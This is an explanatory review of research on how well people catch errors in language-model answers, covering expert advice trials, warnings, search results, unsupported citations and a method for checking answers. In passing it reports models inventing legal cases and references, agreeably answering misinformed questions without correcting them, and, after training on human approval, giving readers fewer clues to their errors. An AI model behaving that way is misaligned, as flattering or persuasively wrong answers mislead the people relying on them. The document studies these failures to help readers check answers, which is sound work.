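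If experts reliably caught a model's mistakes and accepted its correct answers, an expert with a model should outperform the model alone. Trials have not consistently found this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors using GPT-4 with doctors using conventional resources. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well on its own. In two later trials, doctors with a model did better than doctors without one, but not clearly better than the model alone. These results don't show how much accuracy doctors lose by following bad advice and how much by rejecting good advice.

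### Do experts resist better than novices?

Few experiments compare how people with different amounts of expertise respond to the same false advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest, by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not use a language model. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

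| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, but the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time in those cases. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, so a radiologist may reasonably treat a suggestion as a second opinion, which she wouldn't do with a suggested date if she knew the right one by heart. A language model also gives reasons for its answers, which could make wrong advice more persuasive or give an expert more to find fault with.

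The closest evidence on programmers comes from students. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python programming problems, each with a chatbot suggestion written in advance. The researchers put mistakes in six of the suggestions, such as a faulty loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could follow or ignore each suggestion and ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered.

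Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions overall about whether to follow a suggestion (a correlation of 0.37). The study detected this benefit only for good suggestions, which these students rejected less often (a correlation of −0.44). Nothing measured beforehand, including self-rated programming knowledge and knowledge of AI, predicted how often students followed flawed suggestions.

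Pitts and colleagues nevertheless describe programming knowledge as protection against accepting flawed advice. Their results neither show nor rule out that effect. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. The study also relied on students' ratings of their own knowledge, without testing it.

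The students who followed more of the flawed suggestions trusted the chatbot more afterwards (0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). They also described themselves as relying on it more uncritically (0.36), so they had some idea of what they had done. Someone who knows this about himself could decide to check more answers, even if he couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

Medical students also seem able to tell that a chatbot has changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

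Novices can trust a language model too little as well as too much. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 attempts (about 15%), and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13 (about 4%). The paper concludes that the students did not rely on AI too much. But if ChatGPT was usually right, they had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, so the raw counts don't show whether they relied on it too much.

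When people ask their own questions, expertise also affects which answers they get. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed novices, mostly computer science students, using ChatGPT to find faults in machine-learning code. ChatGPT answered even uninformed questions agreeably and didn't firmly correct the mistaken ideas behind them. An expert would have asked different questions and so might have received fewer misleading answers. Experiments that show everyone the same answers don't measure this advantage.

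### Self-reported expertise in the news study

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that expertise predicts how well people judge news texts, with a correlation of 0.35. Participants read short news items and used sliders to rate how likely each was to have been written by a human or a machine, and how likely it was to be legitimate or fake. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, had written nearly all the items.

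The figure of 0.35 is for telling machine text from human text. For telling legitimate news from fake news, the correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy between people. The researchers also checked the machine-written items for factual consistency, because they did not want to test whether people can spot a model's accidental errors. So neither figure measures how well an expert can catch a false answer from a chatbot.

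The "domain expertise" in the paper's summary refers to how familiar participants said they were with fake news, not to their knowledge of the articles' subjects. Participants also rated their familiarity with each item's topic, which is closer to subject knowledge, but the paper doesn't report whether those ratings predicted accuracy.

About 98% of the items were machine-written, and the participants didn't know this. Someone who called every item machine-written would have been right about 98% of the time without being able to tell the difference. People who know a lot about fake news may just be more suspicious, as people who detect lies for a living are, and in this test being suspicious of the author would have given them more right answers whether or not they had any skill. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports 2,318 judgements but says that each of its 1,054 participants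 judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270.

Self-reported expertise may reflect knowledge or only confidence. In studies of bullshit detection, the worst performers overestimated their ability. If the same happens here, some self-declared experts know very little, and the correlation understates how much real knowledge helps. Better-educated people may also both claim more familiarity and judge more carefully, in which case familiarity itself might add nothing. A short factual test on each topic would separate these possibilities better than a rating scale.

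### Does it help to know how models fail?

Teaching everyone how language models go wrong might be easier than teaching them the subject. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tried this with students in their last year of high school. A randomly chosen group read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Everyone then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

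Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the warning text did not significantly reduce this. Those who had read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations, according to a University of Warwick summary of the study. The warning therefore made students worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar with images. In their experiments, described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that became less reliable over time. Encouraging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

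Teaching people about AI had better results in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which reports that it improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. This doesn't contradict Puppart and Aru's result, because people can use a model more carefully without getting better at recognising its false answers.

Training doctors to use language models can also improve their diagnoses. In a randomized trial mentioned in KAUST's announcement, a structured AI course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But a doctor can improve that much by asking better questions and accepting more good answers, without getting better at noticing bad ones. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when given flawed advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show how much flawed advice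 would have affected them.

General knowledge of how models fail applies equally to every answer, so a doctor who knows that ChatGPT is wrong in one case out of ten still doesn't know which one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to show doctors which answers might be wrong. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgements of three other models.

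The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show whether the general figure or the traffic light made the difference, because the same doctors saw both. If the traffic light did, the improvement came from other models' judgements of each answer rather than from the doctors' ability to recognise errors.

Using language models often might teach people things that no course does. A thesis by Kaur, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, suggests that experience with ChatGPT helps people rely on AI advice more appropriately. This is weak evidence, and the effect may be small, because a user who believes a false answer and never checks it learns nothing from the mistake, just as a police officer learns nothing from a lie he never discovers. People who use a model for programming will often find out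 that the code doesn't run, but those who ask about history may never get any feedback.

Experience can also make people overconfident. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a study in which people who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more. The study measured self-assessment, so it doesn't show that these people missed more errors, but an overconfident user sees less reason to check an answer.

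### Errors that professionals let through

These experiments didn't include lawyers, but some lawyers' mistakes are on public record. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had decades of experience, but mainly in state courts, and this case concerned an injury on an international flight. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. Avianca's lawyers exposed the error when they looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

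Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. In some, the lawyer may never have read the model's text carefully. Such a case is evidence of negligence and doesn't show what lawyers can recognise when they try.

Invented references have also got past academic reviewers. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported finding them in dozens of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The reviewers were specialists, and many presumably knew how language models fail. But reviewers mostly assess a paper's argument and results, and few look up every reference. The scientists who judged answers about their own papers read those answers in much the same way.

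In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent works. According to press reports, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law noticed because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. He knew her work, and the book's title was outside her field. Deloitte later agreed to refund part of its fee.

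Unlike the lawyer in New York, the researcher could recognise the false reference himself, because he knew his colleague's publications. Another legal scholar without that knowledge could have read the same title without suspicion. The government officials who accepted the report presumably knew a great deal about its subject, but that didn't help them with its references.

Invented references are also among the easiest errors to prove, because anyone can search for the work and find that it isn't there. A model can also cite a real decision but misstate what the judge held. Searching for the title won't reveal that error, so such cases are probably underrepresented in the public record. The record also leaves out false statements that nobody noticed and those that professionals removed before filing or publishing. It therefore can't show what share of a model's errors experts catch.

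## Checking outside the answer

The researcher who noticed the false reference in Deloitte's report knew his colleague's work. Someone who had never heard of her could have caught the same error by looking for the book in a library catalogue. Such a check tests the claim itself, whether it came from a person or a model. A car buyer can check a salesman's claim that a car has had one owner against the registration record, without knowing whether the salesman lied, didn't care or misread a form.

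People mostly discover real lies from outside evidence too, so the same habit applies to language models. Checking can still fail if the source is wrong or the reader finds the wrong one. *Catch Me if You Search* cites research in which searching online made people more likely to believe misinformation. A model may also have written the source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, mentions a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but a model-written page could easily repeat the error a reader is trying to check.

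### Search results beside the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* tested how much search results help. For each of 54 general questions, the researchers used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to produce a true answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. Each of 560 American adults rated nine answers, three of each kind, to nine different questions.

One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to search Google themselves, using a suggested query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer and their confidence in that rating, both out of 5.

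| | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy: true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Rated accuracy: minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Rated accuracy: major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence: true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence: minor errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence: major errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Search results lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones, so people became better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. The gap in ratings between true answers and those with major errors grew from 0.97 points to 1.34 with supplied results and 1.53 when people did their own searches. For minor errors, it grew from 0.32 to 0.62 and 0.74.

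People still had trouble catching minor errors when they had search results. They rated answers with these errors at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even though the results included a correct answer about nine times out of ten. They may not have noticed where the model's answer differed from the correct one.

People who searched for themselves rated true answers higher, and were more confident in those ratings, than people who saw no results. Their confidence about false answers was not significantly different. No other group rated true answers higher, though the supplied results were just as relevant and correct as the ones people found themselves. The researchers suggest that people are suspicious of evidence an AI system provides to support its own answers.

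Both groups with search results rated the model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without them. A developer that makes errors easier to find may therefore make its product less popular.

The experiment's conditions favored checking, because people could answer most of the questions with Google and one group had to search every time. It shows what people can gain from looking things up, but not how often they would do so without being told to.

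### Passages or a model's explanation

Instead of looking for evidence, a reader can ask a model whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with reading the evidence. The study used 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written to be hard to judge. Eighty participants, split into five groups, each judged 20 claims. Some read passages from Wikipedia, and others read a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had based on those passages. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

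Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But the results were very different when the explanation was wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on claims where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy on claims where it was wrong |
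|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments from GPT-3.5 for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. Showing them the passages as well didn't significantly improve their accuracy, although they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

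Later models are right more often than GPT-3.5, so their explanations might help people judge claims better than passages do on average. If the rates in the table stayed the same, this would happen once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But when the model was wrong, people would still believe 65% of its explanations, whereas people reading passages would misjudge 46% of the same claims.

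Reading arguments for both sides made people more doubtful, but no better at telling when GPT-3.5 was right. They reached its wrong verdicts less often than people who read a single explanation (44% compared with 65%), but they also reached its right verdicts less often (73% compared with 87%). Assuming bell curves of equal width, the figures for each group imply an AUC of about 0.70 for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The figures for people who read the passages imply about 0.74, but with only 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

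One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument in favour repeated this as if it came from Wikipedia, while the argument against gave his correct rank, fifth. Some participants believed the wrong side. They could have settled the question by checking a list of managers by wins, which neither argument included.

People who saw through a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the Bronx cemetery where he was buried. Newer models may give readers fewer such clues, as Wen and colleagues' model did after it was trained on human approval.

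The passages in this experiment contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. One participant accepted a false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, even though he found nothing about eleven tours in his passages, which mentioned only a couple.

### Citations that nobody opens

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers, which should make checking easier. But people trust an answer more when it has links, whether or not they follow them.

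In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Some answers came with one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations increased trust even when they were random, though relevant ones increased it more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

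People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%), even though the researchers counted resting the mouse on a link to see its address as checking. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but it isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw text from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Adding links increased trust in the text by about the same amount whether the links were valid or invented. Perhaps the invented links looked more plausible than Ding and colleagues' random ones, which could point to an unrelated subject. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links encourage some checking.

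The two experiments show that the mere presence of a citation affects trust, which is a problem if the cited page doesn't support the claim. They didn't measure whether people could tell true answers from false ones.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research tools. Between 3 and 13% of the links, depending on the system, didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these pages had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed dead, so developers can largely fix the problem of invented links.

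More often, the page exists but doesn't support the claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Overviews for more than 3,000 health questions in September 2026. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

Other researchers have examined different systems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as its own tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the scientific papers three models cited when answering biomedical questions. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which write long reports with sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026)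 describes a 2025 study of GPT-4o with web search. In a project for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news.

| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | The cited pages supported about 57% |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | All claims in answers that used web search | The citation next to the claim supported 30 to 46%. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any page the system found |
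| *OpenBioRQ* | Papers that exist and that a model cited | 37% supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% were the wrong paper |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations from AI search and deep research tools | 40 to 80% were accurate, depending on the system |
| *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | About 30% lacked support |
| *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* | 98,020 claims in a 2026 study | About 11% lacked sufficient support |
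| EBU | News answers from four assistants | 31% had serious sourcing problems |

The figures vary partly because the researchers counted different things. Some counted only claims with a citation, while others counted every claim or whole answers. They also differed on whether partial support was enough.

A model may have found good evidence and failed to cite it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up medical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% after another model searched the text Claude had read for the missing evidence.

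Automatic checks can also exaggerate the problem. Agnoli and colleagues compared their program's results on 100 statements with human readers' judgments and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of these, the readers found support that the program had missed. The 57% in the table is corrected for such errors.

Even so, most of these studies found too many unsupported claims for a reader to treat a citation as proof. Support also tends to be missing more often where people need it most. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 17.6% of Overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

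A claim may be true even though the cited page doesn't support it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company Oumi analyzed Google's AI Overviews and judged about nine out of ten answers accurate. Among the accurate answers, the share whose linked pages didn't fully support them rose from 37% with the Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between an Overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it.

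*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that claims that no retrieved page supported were less factual than the rest. So a missing source is a reason to check a claim further, especially if no other page supports it either.

### Do warnings and other aids help?

People rarely open the sources, so researchers have looked for other ways to help them judge answers. These methods should make people better at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, not just more suspicious of every answer.

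The evidence on general warnings is mixed. *Catch Me if You Search* reports that Nahar and colleagues found in 2024 that a warning helped people tell a model's false answers from genuine ones. But Puppart and Aru's warning made students worse at telling ChatGPT's right answers to puzzles from its wrong ones. A warning may prompt people to look for errors they know enough to spot, but it can't help them solve a puzzle that is too hard for them.

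Li and Aral also tested the notice in which Google explains how its AI search works. On average, it had no effect on trust, but it made people who had never used generative AI trust the answers more, perhaps because it said that Google's use of good web pages reduced errors.

Colouring the passages a model is unsure of seems to make people more doubtful in general. In the same experiment, some participants saw uncertain text in orange, and others also saw confident text in green. Both versions lowered trust, although the green text should have reassured people. Participants didn't have to tell true statements from false ones, so the results don't show whether their judgement improved. Colouring could help people tell them apart if the orange fell mostly on false statements, just as readers did better when a model's wording matched its internal confidence.

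There is still no good evidence that short courses make people better at telling a model's errors from its correct answers. Qazi and colleagues' trial can't show whether they do, because all its doctors had taken a course.

Courses that teach people to check other sources are more promising. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and were often misled by its appearance. The fact-checkers soon left to read about it elsewhere, and reached better conclusions in less time. Wineburg and colleagues later taught this method to American high-school students in six lessons, and the students got better at evaluating online sources. Nobody seems to have tested whether such lessons help people judge a chatbot's answers.

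A second model can check far more claims than a person can, but it tends to miss the harder errors. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a program was set to catch 90% of unsupported citations in a test where they were easy to spot. At the same setting, it caught only 37% of harder examples that people had labelled. A stricter setting would catch more but leave people with more citations to review.

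Si and colleagues' experiment also tested the use of a second model, since GPT-3.5 judged claims that other people had written. It made participants more accurate overall but misled them when it was wrong. Like the traffic light shown to doctors in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, it gave people another model's judgement rather than improving their own.

A safer use of a second model is to have it find the evidence. A reader can ask it to copy the sentence that supports a claim, and the reader can then search for that sentence on the cited page. If the sentence is there, the reader can decide whether it supports the claim, and if it isn't, the reader knows not to rely on it.

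### How to check an answer without checking everything

Checking every claim in an answer would take longer than most people are willing to spend. Si and colleagues' participants needed two and a half minutes to check each claim with passages, and at that rate ten claims would take 25 minutes. It makes sense to begin with the quickest steps.

The easiest step is to work out how much an error would matter. If a claim has a 3% chance of being false, and acting on it would then waste £500, the expected loss is £15, which is worth a few minutes' checking. If nothing depends on the answer, the reader can accept it without checking.

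The reader should then pick out the claims that carry the conclusion. Suppose an answer recommends a used car and makes ten claims about it, each with a 3% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

An answer with ten claims can have a 26% chance of containing an error even though each claim is very likely to be true. Checking three claims at random and finding them correct lowers this only to 19%, because any of the other seven could still be wrong. If exactly one of the ten is false, three random checks will find it 30% of the time.

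A reader can improve these odds a little by checking the claims he trusts least. If he had an AUC of 0.60, like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, and checked his three least trusted claims, he would find the false one about 42% of the time, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

But the buyer doesn't need every claim to be true. Perhaps the recommendation depends on only two of the ten, that the manufacturer has fixed a fault in the brakes and that the engine doesn't need an expensive new part soon. The other eight might describe the car's history, colours and reviews. To find the important claims, he can ask whether he would still buy the car if a given claim were false.

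The chance that at least one of the two important claims is false is about 6%. Checking both removes this risk if the checks are reliable. Checking two of the ten claims at random would leave it at almost 5%. Choosing claims by importance therefore protects the decision much better for the same amount of work.

Errors in a real answer often aren't independent. If a model has confused two versions of the car, it may get the engine, the fuel consumption and the repair costs all wrong. A reader who finds one error should check related claims before relying on them, even those he had planned to skip.

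The last step is to open the source. A reader can quickly see whether the link works and whether the page is about the right subject, but should also find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including any number, date or condition. In *OpenBioRQ*, almost half of the citations to real papers only partly supported the claim, so a page on the right subject may not fully support it. For example, a page might say that a repair fixed the brakes on cars built after 2021, when the car for sale dates from 2019.

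The passage may also be far down the page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that a program that reads only the beginning of a source will wrongly reject many good citations, and a hurried reader could make the same mistake. The browser's search function helps the reader find the passage, especially if it contains a name or a number.

Developers could make checking easier. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research tools should link every key claim to its specific evidence, show where sources disagree and keep the effort of checking low. A link to the exact paragraph would save the reader from searching a 40-page report.

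If the cited page doesn't support an important claim, the claim may still be true, so the reader should check it elsewhere, ideally in an authoritative source such as the manufacturer's recall database for the brakes or the patient leaflet for a drug dose. Two websites that copied the same text count as one source. If he can't find a reliable source and an error would be serious, he can ask someone qualified, such as a mechanic or a pharmacist, or not act on the answer.
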